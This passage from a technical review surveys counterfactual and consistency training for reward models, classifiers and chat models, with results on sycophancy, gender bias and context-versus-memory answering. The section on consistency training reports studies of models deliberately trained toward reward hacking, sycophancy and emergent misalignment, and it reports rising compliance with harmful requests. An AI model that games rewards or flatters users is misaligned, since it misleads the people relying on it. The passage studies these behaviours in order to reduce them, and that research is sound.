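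To make ties, Crome puts two answers under an unrelated question, such as two answers about the benefits of exercise under a question about tax. Neither answers the question, so the reward model should score them equally, regardless of length or formatting. The total loss is the sum of the preference loss and the tie loss, weighted equally. The formula in the June 2025 version subtracts the tie loss, which would reward large gaps between tied answers, so anyone who copies it should change the sign.

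The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a set of rated answers, and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. With the Bradley–Terry loss and Gemma-2-9B as the starting model, accuracy was 79.1% after training on the original data, 83.5% with an earlier augmentation method called RRM, and 85.5% with Crome. The largest gain was on safety questions, from 69.3% to 84.1%. Crome scored lower than RRM on the hard chat questions, at 65.8% compared with 69.2%.

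Some of these gains may have come from the language model that wrote the pairs, Gemini 2.0 Flash, since its edits carry information about what a safe or correct answer looks like. The researchers repeated the experiment with a different generator, Gemma-3-27B, and with reward models that compare two answers directly. Accuracy was 85.2% with Crome and 80.6% without it. On reworded and cluttered versions of the benchmark, it was 67.9% with Crome and 60.0% without.

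Every version with ties did better than a version with only the quality edits, so the ties contributed to the improvement. Ties under unrelated questions gave the highest score on RewardBench. On the reworded benchmark, the best ties paired the better answer with a rewrite of the worse answer that had the better answer's content but kept the worse answer's style. These are effectively label-preserving pairs, so it makes sense that they helped most when only the wording changed.

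None of these tests compares the reward models' skew with a human rate. Crome's ties should limit overcorrection in theory, but the benchmark scores do not show whether they did.

### Reweighting the real examples

Counterfactuals can also guide training without becoming training examples. DynaCF, a method by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, uses them to measure how far each real comparison depends on style, and gives the most dependent ones less weight. Fixed rules produce up to six edited versions of the preferred answer, for example by removing headings, repeated sentences or overconfident phrases. The method then calculates

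s = average of |m − m′| + μ · (share of edits with m′ < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Here m is the margin with the original answer, m′ is the margin with an edited answer, and μ is an extra penalty for edits that make the model prefer the rejected answer. The weight w multiplies each comparison's ordinary preference loss. If the original margin is 1.2 and two edits give margins of 0.9 and 0.7, the average shift is 0.4 and the weight is 0.6. The weight is never below 0.1, so every comparison still contributes to the loss.

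The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on human preference data and tested them on RM-Bench, which includes a hard subset where superficial cues are poor indicators of quality.

| Model and training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary preference loss | 91.3% | 41.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary preference loss | 90.3% | 49.8% | 72.2% |
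| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 54.4% | 74.2% |

DynaCF helped where style is misleading and did almost no harm elsewhere. The gains were smaller on two other benchmarks, and on one of them the larger model improved by only 0.1 points.

When Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller model on the edited comparisons, its RM-Bench score fell from 73.1% to 72.6%, or to 71.8% when these comparisons had more weight. Both scores are still well above 69.0%, and the first drop is small enough to be chance. The added comparisons were also one-sided. The edits stripped formatting only from the preferred answer, so plainer answers won more often in the training data. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on pairs that include ties or mirror images.

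Reweighting reduces how much a reward model learns from comparisons where it relies on style, but it provides no examples in which relying on style gives the wrong answer. Reweighting may be enough while the model is still forming an association, but reversing an existing association probably requires examples that penalise it.

### Models that echo the user

Chat models often agree with a user's stated opinion, even when it is wrong. Here the opinion is the cue, and the same question with and without it forms a label-preserving pair.

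An early attempt to correct this used the ordinary loss. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, turned examples from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. In each prompt, an invented user agreed or disagreed with the claim regardless of whether it was true, and the model had to judge whether it was true. A model that always agrees or always disagrees with the user gets many of these wrong.

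The researchers first removed every claim that the model misjudged when no user gave an opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct label looks random to it, and training may teach it to answer at random whenever a user gives an opinion. They then fine-tuned Google's Flan-PaLM models for 1,000 steps on a mixture of five parts new data to one part ordinary instruction data.

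On questions with no correct answer, such as political ones, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The researchers also tested false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all such sums when the user expressed no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. After training, the larger models rejected them almost every time, though the 62-billion-parameter model needed the filtering step to do so and behaved erratically without it. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept every false sum, with or without filtering.

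Because all the sums were false, a model that had learned to disagree with everything would also have scored perfectly. A better test would include true sums that the user endorses, to show whether the model had overcorrected.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, removed the need for labels. Their method samples the model's own answer ŷ to a plain prompt, then fine-tunes the model to give the same answer when the prompt also contains the cue:

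L = −log p(ŷ | prompt with the cue)

Like logit pairing, this method trains a model to give both prompts the same answer. Logit pairing can move both outputs towards each other, but this method uses the answer to the plain prompt as a fixed target. The model also writes the targets itself, so the training does not impose another writer's style.

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo with one cue and tested it with nine, on seven question-answering tasks. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the training cue, and by an average of 37% with the other cues. The effect therefore partly carried over to cues that weren't used in training.

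In 2025, Irpan and colleagues extended the idea to a model's internal activations. Their version trains the model's activations on the prompt with the cue to match those on the plain prompt, instead of training the model to produce the same words.

### When consistency makes a behaviour firmer

Both methods train the model to respond to prompts with the cue as it does to plain prompts. Suppose a model gives an unwanted answer to 10% of plain prompts and 60% of prompts with the cue. If training succeeds completely, the rate on cued prompts falls to 10%. But if the model gives the unwanted answer to 80% of plain prompts, the same training raises the rate on cued prompts to 80%.

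Africa and Mani (2026) tested this risk in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, using open models they had trained to misbehave in one of four ways. Some exploited flaws in how a task was scored (reward hacking). Others gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on a narrow set of bad examples (emergent misalignment). A third group predicted restaurant ratings from cues such as the mention of "ambiance", and a fourth confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

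The table shows the average change in how often the models misbehaved, in percentage points, and the share of 20 runs in which the behaviour became less common.

| Behaviour | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 (95% of runs) | −55.2 (100%) |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 (95%) | −17.2 (95%) |
| Reliance on cues in restaurant reviews | −13.2 (70%) | +9.5 (30%) |
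| Sycophancy | +10.0 (35%) | +18.8 (10%) |

Consistency training greatly reduced the first two behaviours and made sycophancy more common, but the increase is statistically clear only for matching activations. With matched answers, sycophancy increased in 13 of the 20 runs, which could easily happen by chance. The results for restaurant reviews, the closest of the four to the associations in classifiers, are also compatible with no effect.

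Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier findings to the models' starting point. Irpan and colleagues worked with ordinary chat models, whose answers to plain prompts are usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their answers to plain prompts often contained the behaviour that training was supposed to remove. A comparison of Llama models supports this explanation. Averaged across their consistency methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base models, which had received no instruction tuning before the researchers made them sycophantic, and fell by 0.2 points in instruction-tuned versions.

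They also suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviours that are stable across prompts and weakens erratic ones. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward-hacking answers varied widely. When a small and a large Llama model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison covers only two behaviours, so it can't establish a general rule.

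Further training alone explains part of the effect. Africa and Mani also fine-tuned models on the models' own most likely answers, without any step to enforce consistency. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, and sycophancy barely changed. A builder can isolate the effect of the pairs by running the same control, with the model's own answers to plain prompts and the same number of training steps, and subtracting the change it produces.

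Before consistency training, the builder should measure the unwanted behaviour on plain prompts. If it is common, Africa and Mani recommend reducing it first with labelled examples or human feedback. If correct answers are available, the builder can also delete wrong answers from the targets, much as Wei and colleagues deleted claims that their models misjudged.

### Learning rate and amount of data

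A few hundred pairs can be enough to change a large model's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues made three passes over 500 to 1,000 examples per cue, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues made one pass over a full preference dataset, with a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. Both used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. These values are reasonable starting points for LoRA on models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, but neither paper shows that they are the best.

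Copying only the learning rate used by Bharadwaj and colleagues could give a very different amount of training, because the number of updates also matters. They used batches of 16 for their smallest models and 2 for their largest. If each batch produced one update, three passes over 1,000 examples came to about 190 updates for the smallest models and 1,500 for the largest.

The training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because with one-sided pairs it keeps falling after the model has passed the target. The builder should save the model at regular intervals and measure each version's skew or flip rate on development pairs, which are separate from the training pairs and the final test. The best version is the one closest to the target. If the measure jumps past the target between two saved versions, a lower learning rate or more frequent measurements will help.

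The builder can also train on several cues together, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness. The table compares the resulting skew with the human rate.

| Cue | Before training | After joint training | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 45.2% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | about 23% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | 38.5% | – |

Jargon came close to the target, while length moved only a little more than halfway to it. Different cues may therefore need different numbers of pairs, even in a single training run.

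### Checks on general ability

Each saved version also needs tests unrelated to the cue. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiments, RewardBench scores hardly changed after training on one cue and fell by about 0.9% on average after joint training. They call RewardBench a coarse measure of how useful a model is in practice, so a stable score does not rule out losses on particular tasks.

Safety needs a separate check, because consistency training can make a model comply more with harmful requests even when the training is not about them. Africa and Mani tested their models on StrongREJECT, which scores how fully a model complies with such requests. The average score rose from 0.003 before training to 0.113 afterwards, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A builder who measured only the targeted behaviour would have missed the change.

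For a classifier, the equivalent checks are accuracy on ordinary test data and on every combination of class and cue. For a chat model, they should include ordinary questions, harmful requests, and cases in which the user is right, to test whether the model has learned to contradict people.

### Repeated rounds

After one round of training, a model gets many of the pairs right and learns little more from them. Developers can then look for the phrasings, topics and cue strengths that still mislead the model, write new examples with them, and train again.

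Evidence that this works better than writing all the examples at once is mostly indirect. Bender and colleagues' image method repeats its cycle of editing and retraining, and Crome uses one targeted selection, keeping only the added pairs that a baseline reward model gets wrong or is unsure about. Liu and colleagues' results show more directly that a model's weaknesses change during training. Calculating their weights once, before training, gave the smaller model a score of 66.4% on RM-Bench, below the 69.0% it reached with no reweighting. Calculating them once after a short warm-up gave 67.7%. Recalculating them during training gave 70.6%, rising to 73.1% with more frequent recalculation, and the full method needed only about 12% more computation.

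Those results may overstate how unreliable early measurements are for other models. A new reward model has not yet learned to score answers when training starts, so measurements taken then are especially unreliable. A chat model or a trained classifier already has stable associations, so an early measurement of them is likely to stay useful for longer.

Choosing training examples from the model's mistakes can bring back one-sided pairs. Suppose a reward model adds two points for the cue, and the better answer leads by one point in quality. When the worse answer has the cue, the margin is −1 and the model ranks the worse answer higher. When the better answer has the cue, the margin is 3 and the model ranks the pair correctly. A filter that keeps only the mistakes will discard every mirror pair and leave a set in which only the worse answers have the cue. The builder should keep or write the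 mirror pair for each mistake, even though the model already ranks it correctly.

New examples should be added to the earlier ones rather than replace them, since training on only the latest mistakes could undo previous gains. Restarting from the original model each round takes more compute, but it makes the rounds easier to compare because each version has had the same kind of training on a larger dataset.

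After the development pairs have guided several rounds, they are no longer a good test, because the builder has chosen examples to suit them. The builder should therefore leave the final test pairs, including the held-out phrasings, unused until after the last round. The builder can stop when the development results for each cue are within the range set before training and another round no longer improves them. If a measure has overshot its target, more pairs of the same kind will make the error worse, so the next round should add ties or examples in which the cue accompanies the right answer.

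## Results on classifiers and stereotypes

Training on pairs usually makes a classifier better at similar pairs. Since 2020, researchers have disagreed about whether it also helps on text from other sources. Tests on such text matter because a classifier can do well on held-out pairs by learning the habits of the people who edited the examples.

### The early dispute

In their film-review experiment, Kaushik and colleagues also trained a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads a text in both directions. They trained it on 1,707 original reviews, on their 1,707 rewrites, or on both, and tested it on another 488 originals and their rewrites.

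| Training data | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewrites | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The classifier trained on originals did little better than guessing on the rewrites. Adding the rewrites to its training data fixed this without lowering accuracy on the originals. Accuracy on the originals rose by 2.4 points, but this is within the margin of error, and the combined training set also had twice as many reviews. When trained only on originals, BERT lost less accuracy on the rewrites than the first classifier did, and it had already learned from far more text.

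The classifier trained on both sets was ten points more accurate on the rewrites than on the originals. Editors reversing a review's verdict may state the new verdict more plainly than reviewers state theirs, so results on held-out rewrites probably overstate how well a classifier labels ordinary reviews.

The researchers also had workers edit 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI, kept about 2,270 of them, and used about 1,670 for training. Workers rewrote each pair four times, changing the first sentence twice and the second sentence twice, to cover both of the other labels. BERT trained on the original pairs lost more than 30 points of accuracy when tested on pairs with a revised first sentence. It improved greatly after training on the combined original and revised pairs. A Bi-LSTM given only the second sentence labelled 69% of the original pairs correctly. When it was trained on second sentences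 from the combined data, it did hardly better than guessing, so those sentences alone no longer predicted the label.

All of these tests used text from the same sources as the training data. In their later paper, Kaushik and colleagues reported that models trained on originals and rewrites also did better on other kinds of text. Along with the measurement-error explanation, they proposed a test of whether editors had changed the right words. If so, randomly replacing words in the edited passages should lower accuracy on text from any source, while replacing words in the other passages should disrupt misleading cues and so improve accuracy on text from other sources. They found this pattern across many models and types of text. This suggests that the edited words matter, but it does not show that the editors changed every kind of word that matters.

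A fair comparison also has to control for the amount of training data. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) did this by fine-tuning RoBERTa on the 1,700 original SNLI examples, on those originals plus their rewrites (8,300 examples in all), or on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested each version on MNLI, which draws on ten sources of text, whereas SNLI is based on descriptions of scenes.

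Adding the rewrites to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but adding ordinary examples improved it just as much. Huang and colleagues suggest that variety explains the improvement. The originals contained 21,500 distinct four-word phrases, the set with rewrites contained 42,500, and the ordinary set of the same size contained 60,200. A rewrite repeats most of its original, so it adds less new language than a fresh example. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the comparison covers only three training sets.

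The researchers also argued that paying for edits had no obvious value if writing a new example takes about as long. Kaushik and colleagues had paid workers 65 cents per revision, but a language model can now rewrite a review for a fraction of a cent, which weakens that argument. The lower price would still not explain why the edited data failed to outperform ordinary data on MNLI.

### Features the editors did not change

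One explanation, from Joshi and He (2022) in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, is that balancing removes the predictive value of every feature the edits leave unchanged, including features that should affect the answer.

Suppose a sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The model must judge whether "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true given that description. An editor can make this second sentence false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number of children is correct in both the true and the false sentences. A model can learn to classify these pairs without using the number, so it may label a sentence about three children as true.

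Joshi and He formalise this with a linear model. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let each feature be

xᵢ = mᵢ·y + noise

where mᵢ is the feature's strength and the noise has a variance of 1. Features x₁ and x₂ are valid, and x₃ is a misleading cue. The squared strengths of the valid features add up to 1, and the cue also has a strength of 1. Ordinary regression gives each feature the weight

wᵢ = mᵢ / (1 + sum of the squared strengths)

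with the sum taken over the features that predict the label in the training data.

Suppose every example is paired with a rewrite in which the editor reverses x₁ and the label but leaves x₂ and x₃ alone. In the combined data, x₁ still predicts the label, but x₂ and x₃ point to the right label in the originals and the wrong one in the rewrites, so their weights fall to zero. The table shows the weights when x₁ has a strength of 0.5.

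| Feature | Strength | Ideal weight | Weight without edits | Weight after editing x₁ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, valid and edited | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| x₂, valid but unedited | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0 |
| x₃, misleading cue | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The edits stop the model from relying on the cue, but they also make it ignore the stronger of the two valid features. Joshi and He measure the error as the average squared difference between the model's output and the ideal model's, on test data where the cue no longer predicts the label. This error is 0.17 without edits and 0.30 with them, and it would be zero if the editors had changed both valid features.

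More generally, if a is the squared strength of the edited feature, the error after incomplete edits is

(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

Without edits, the error is always 1/6, so incomplete edits do harm when a is below 0.5. Joshi and He give a threshold of about 0.77, but their definitions lead to 0.5. In the example, a is 0.25, so incomplete edits should do harm under either threshold.

They then tested the prediction on the human-edited SNLI data. They sorted the edits by type and fine-tuned RoBERTa either on 700 originals and 700 edited versions of one type, or on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy on test examples made with each type of edit.

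| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Pairs with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Pairs with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Pairs with phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

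The models trained on pairs did worse than the model trained on ordinary examples in 11 of 15 cases where the type of edit was absent from training. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but others are large. For example, training on insertions lowered accuracy on negation edits by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements carried over best to other types of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that includes many smaller changes.

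The harm was rarer on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where models trained on one type of edit did worse than the baseline in only 2 of 12 tests on other types. A likely reason is that only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were counterfactual, so features that the editors left alone still predicted the answer. A mixture like this protects valid features but preserves more of the unwanted correlation.

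Joshi and He's results on MNLI agree with those of Huang and colleagues. RoBERTa scored 70.0% after training on the edited data and 73.8% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. BERT scored 60.2% and 59.7%, respectively. RoBERTa was pre-trained on more text than BERT, which may have helped it learn varied features from ordinary examples. The edited data had an advantage only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples.

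### Replacing one cue with another

Edits can also strengthen a misleading cue. In SNLI, a word such as "not" in the second sentence often accompanies a contradiction. Joshi and He found that this correlation was stronger in the human-edited data than in the original data. Editors can create a contradiction by inserting "not", and if many do, the edits strengthen the correlation they were supposed to remove.

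Models trained on the edited data consequently did worse on examples where negation misleads. On MNLI examples that contain negation but are not contradictions, their accuracy was 55.7%, compared with 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Huang and colleagues found a similar effect when they added "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which leaves its truth unchanged. RoBERTa did worse on these examples when the rewrites were added to the 1,700 originals than when it was trained on the originals alone.

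This can be true even though Kaushik and colleagues found that a model could no longer predict the label from the second sentence alone. A cue that appears in few examples has little effect on average accuracy, so an overall check may miss one that has become stronger. A builder should therefore repeat the word-label counts on the combined data.

Joshi and He found the same problem with shared words. Among examples whose sentences shared more than 90% of their words, "entailment" was more frequent in the edited data than in the originals. They could not show that this made the models worse, because accuracy on the HANS examples designed to expose the cue was below 10% after training on either kind of data.

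Reducing an image classifier's reliance on one cue can also increase its reliance on another. Li and colleagues found this in 2023 and named it the Whac-a-Mole effect, according to *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). *Peel, Don't Whack* also notes that any set of edits covers only some of the cues in real data.

Joshi and He's linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose an image classifier can use one valid feature and two misleading cues, the background and a watermark, all of strength 1. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 0.25. If label-preserving pairs then make the background uninformative, its weight falls to zero and the other two weights rise to 0.33. The table shows the resulting accuracy when a cue's usual relationship with the class holds and when it is reversed.

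| Reversed cues | Before balancing the background | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 96% | 92% |
| Background only | 72% | 92% |
| Watermark only | 72% | 50% |
| Both | 28% | 50% |

When only the watermark is misleading, the original classifier can still use the background to reach the right answer. Balancing the background removes that cue, and accuracy falls from 72% to chance. Worst-group accuracy still rises from 28% to 50%. A developer who tested only for backgrounds would see a large improvement and miss the drop in accuracy when the watermark is misleading.

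*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that most evaluations mainly confirm that a model avoids known cues and do not assess whether it uses relevant features instead. For example, Qraitem and colleagues' experiments on separate training stages measured only one cue in each image dataset. Reliance on that cue fell, but the experiments could not have detected an increase in reliance on another.

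### Varied and targeted edits

If the problem is that editors change too few features, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He tested this by adding types of edit one at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 examples. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of types increased, and with every type included, it was higher than with the same amount of ordinary data. This is good evidence that variety helps. Collecting more human edits did not extend the advantage to larger training sets, probably because people kept making similar changes.

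Another way to add variety is to let a language model make larger changes. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) generated rewrites that resembled the original review without staying close to its wording. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both the original kind of text and text from elsewhere, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. In Jin and colleagues' tests of CoBA, varied rewrites that targeted no cue did about as well as targeted ones on one of two outside review collections. Variety is therefore a better-supported explanation than targeting for the gains on outside text.

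The method may also work better on reviews than on inference problems. Reversing the sentiment of a long review usually means changing several judgements, so one rewrite edits many valid features. Reversing an inference label can take a single word. The other valid features then appear equally often with both labels, so the model can't use them to predict the label.

Román Jaimes's December 2025 study tests targeted edits for natural language inference. GPT-5-mini rewrote the first sentence of SNLI examples that contained any of twenty cue phrases, such as "nobody is". Jaimes kept only the rewrites that both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved. The classifier, ELECTRA-Small, had already been trained on about 550,000 SNLI examples. Training it on the 14,631 pairs of original and rewritten examples, mixed with ordinary examples, raised its consistency on 468 held-out pairs by 17.5 points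 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by one point.

The gain is much larger than the margin of error, which is about four points. Extra data is also unlikely to explain it, since the classifier had already seen so many ordinary examples. Consistency levelled off at around 81% as the number of pairs grew, so more pairs of the same kind would probably add little.

Still, the study does not answer Huang and colleagues' objection, because it did not test the classifier on MNLI or other outside text. Its test pairs targeted the same kind of cue phrase as the training pairs, so the results cannot show whether the classifier began to rely more on other cues.

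The labels may also transfer badly to other kinds of text. The prompt told the judges to treat the first sentence as a complete description of a scene and to assume that anything it left out was absent. Under this rule, a sentence about a dog contradicts a description that mentions no dog. The rule is reasonable for photo captions, but a letter or a news report leaves out many things that are true. A classifier that learned the rule from these pairs might find too many contradictions in such texts.

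### Gender and user opinions

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) compares a method that needs no training against balanced fine-tuning. The method creates a version of each test input for every value of a cue, then averages the model's predictions across the versions. For example, it would classify a biography twice, once written as a man's and once as a woman's, and average the two predictions.

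They tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families. In one task, the models had to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies, and the cue was gender. In the other, they judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and the cue was a sentence at the end giving the user's opinion, such as "I think this solution is correct."

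For each task, the researchers fine-tuned the models separately on a skewed dataset and a balanced one. In the skewed biographies, 95% of attorneys were men and 95% of paralegals were women. Each biography dataset had 2,000 biographies, and each maths dataset had 3,500 solutions. The balanced biographies mixed real texts with versions in which Claude Opus had changed the person's gender. They did not include both versions of every biography, so the experiment tests balancing with counterfactuals but not whether complete pairs would work better.

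The results use AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score below 0.5 means the model usually ranks the two in the wrong order. The table gives averages over the six models, for fine-tuning on the answer only.

| Task and training | Cue usually right | Cue uninformative | Cue usually wrong |
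|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Occupation, skewed data | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Occupation, balanced data | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| Maths, no fine-tuning | 0.948 | 0.549 | 0.113 |
| Maths, skewed data | 0.964 | 0.583 | 0.077 |
| Maths, balanced data | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.791 |

Without fine-tuning, the models mostly repeated the user's opinion of the maths solutions. After balanced fine-tuning, their scores were almost the same whether that opinion was usually right or usually wrong. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can suppress an association a model already has. The test used the same three opinion sentences as the training, so the evidence covers only that wording. A user who argues for the wrong answer at length might still sway the model.

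The models relied much less on gender to begin with. Their score was 0.052 lower when gender was misleading than when it was helpful, and balanced fine-tuning reduced this difference to 0.011. It also improved overall performance. Scores fell only where the stereotype holds, from 0.992 to 0.956, because models trained on skewed data could use gender there.

Balanced fine-tuning always started from the original models, so the experiment does not show whether it could repair a model already trained on the skewed biographies. Averaging predictions over edited inputs did repair such models for gender, raising their score on the reversed test from 0.378 to 0.945, the same as balanced fine-tuning. For maths, averaging reached only 0.676, compared with 0.791 for balanced fine-tuning. Averaging is useful when a builder cannot retrain the model, but it needs a prediction for every value of the cue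 and works only for cues the builder knows about.

In Matton and colleagues' experiments, balanced fine-tuning scored 0.791 on the reversed maths test when the models were trained to predict only the answer, but 0.688 when they were trained to predict the rest of the text too. Applying the loss only to the answer is therefore probably better for a classifier.

Male paralegals were rare in the source data, so at least 228 of the 276 male paralegal biographies in the reversed test were edited biographies of women. The researchers included equal numbers of edited biographies in both occupations so that a model couldn't identify the occupation from the editing alone. But real male paralegals may describe their work differently from women, and the test includes too few of them to tell. Each model was also trained only once per setting.

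### Decisions and benchmark scores

Improving a model's score on a bias benchmark may not improve its decisions about people, or vice versa. Matton and colleagues measured decisions but report no benchmark scores. The Context-CDA experiments measured benchmark scores and found a small drop in BERT's preference for stereotypical completions, but did not test whether this changed any decision. Neither study can therefore show whether benchmark scores and decisions improve together.

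Matton and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a difference. One variant of their method weights the edited inputs unequally, giving more weight to whichever version of a biography the model assigns a higher probability as text. This should work if the model's text probabilities link gender and occupation in the same way as its decisions do.

For models trained to predict the whole text, this weighting worked slightly better than equal weights (0.930 compared with 0.913). For models trained to predict only the answer, it did much worse (0.814 compared with 0.945). The researchers had expected this, because training on the answer alone does not necessarily make the text probabilities consistent with the decisions.

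Benchmarks such as the one used for Context-CDA compare the probabilities a model assigns to different completions. They could therefore miss cases where fine-tuning introduced a stereotype into a model's decisions or where balanced data reduced one. The evidence is indirect, because the weighting could also fail if the edited biographies sounded less natural for one gender.

A builder should therefore test the decision the model will actually make. For a system that ranks job applicants, this means submitting the same application with the applicant's gender changed and recording how far its ranking moves. Distinguishing attorneys from paralegals is an easier case, because each biography has a known correct answer and the researchers could edit the obvious signs of gender. An application can also suggest gender through a school, a sport or a career break, which swapping names and pronouns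 would not change, so a model could do well on the swap test and still rely on those cues.

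## Results on remembered facts

Remembered facts differ from the associations in the last section because they are often true, and a model needs them whenever the prompt doesn't supply the answer. A developer may want a model to answer from the text it is given, even when that text contradicts its memory, or to stop stating a fact altogether, for example because it is private.

Answering correctly from a passage does not show that a model has stopped producing the fact it remembers. In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) trained a model to give two answers to each question, one from a supplied passage and one from memory. They replaced Michelangelo's name with John Locke's in a passage about Michelangelo, then asked who created the Pietà and painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. The model answered "John Locke" from the passage and "Michelangelo" from memory. A test that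 scored only the passage answer would have counted this output as fully correct, even though it also contained the remembered fact.

The training loss explains why a model can achieve one aim without the other. Training lowers −log p(a′ | c′, q), where c′ is an altered passage, q a question and a′ the replacement answer. This rewards the replacement answer only when the altered passage is present, and does not directly train the model's answer to the question alone.

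### Training on replaced answers

Longpre and colleagues introduced replaced-answer training in 2021. For each question whose answer is a name, a program makes a label-flipping pair by replacing that name throughout the passage with another name of the same type.

Aharoni and colleagues applied this method to Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google. They had 85,540 real training examples and could make altered versions of 30,653. They also paired every question with an empty passage and with a random one, and trained the model to answer "unanswerable" in both cases. The table shows results for the versions of T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, that gave only an answer based on the passage.

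| Training examples | Correct on original passages | Correct on altered passages | "Unanswerable" on random passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 79.3% | 66.8% | – |
| Original and altered | 80.7% | 79.6% | – |
| Original, empty and random | 80.8% | 69.3% | 27.7% |
| All four | 78.3% | 85.0% | 99.3% |

Training on altered passages raised accuracy on conflicts by 13 points without lowering it on ordinary passages. The model also learned to reject random passages, which it had mostly failed to learn from random passages alone. In the two-answer version without altered passages, the model gave the same answer twice whenever it failed to reject a random passage. In many of these cases it copied its remembered answer into the passage answer, though in 176 of 879 it took both answers from the random passage. Memory and text usually agree on original passages, so a model trained only on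 those gains little by distinguishing the two.

In the last row, the model did better on altered passages than on the originals. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that it may have detected that the altered text was unnatural. In a passage where Brazil borders Poland, Slovakia and Hungary, the name that doesn't belong is also the answer, so a model could learn to pick the odd name without reading the passage properly. Dataset builders can make this cue less useful by also replacing names that are not the answer, in both the real and the altered passages.

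In the same year, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, set out a fuller rule for when a passage should override memory. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, uses these targets:

M′(c + q) = a, if passage c contains the answer a

M′(c + q) = M(q), if it does not

When the passage is irrelevant, the training target is the answer the original model gave without a passage. The fine-tuned model also labels each answer, for example "from context" or "irrelevant context". Both models were asked which group Dave Gilmour and Roger Waters belonged to, with a passage altered to name the Rolling Stones. The fine-tuned model answered "The Rolling Stones (from context)", and the original model answered "Pink Floyd".

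The rule for irrelevant passages corrects a fault in ordinary question-answering data. Search systems often attach a passage that mentions the right subject but doesn't answer the question. If the training target is still the correct answer, the model can lower its loss only by ignoring the passage. Li and colleagues found that such noise made models more likely to ignore relevant passages too. They therefore filtered the data for passages that implied the answer, because checking that the answer appeared in the text wasn't enough. However, their rule also trains a model that remembers something wrong to repeat it whenever the passage doesn't help.

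Recent models need less of this training than models from 2022 did. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models first answered from memory and then saw the sentence, the rates for Claude and GPT-5.5 fell to about 85%. Well-known facts were harder to override. In this second test, Llama 4 Maverick gave the false answer to 84.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 53.8% of questions about popular ones.

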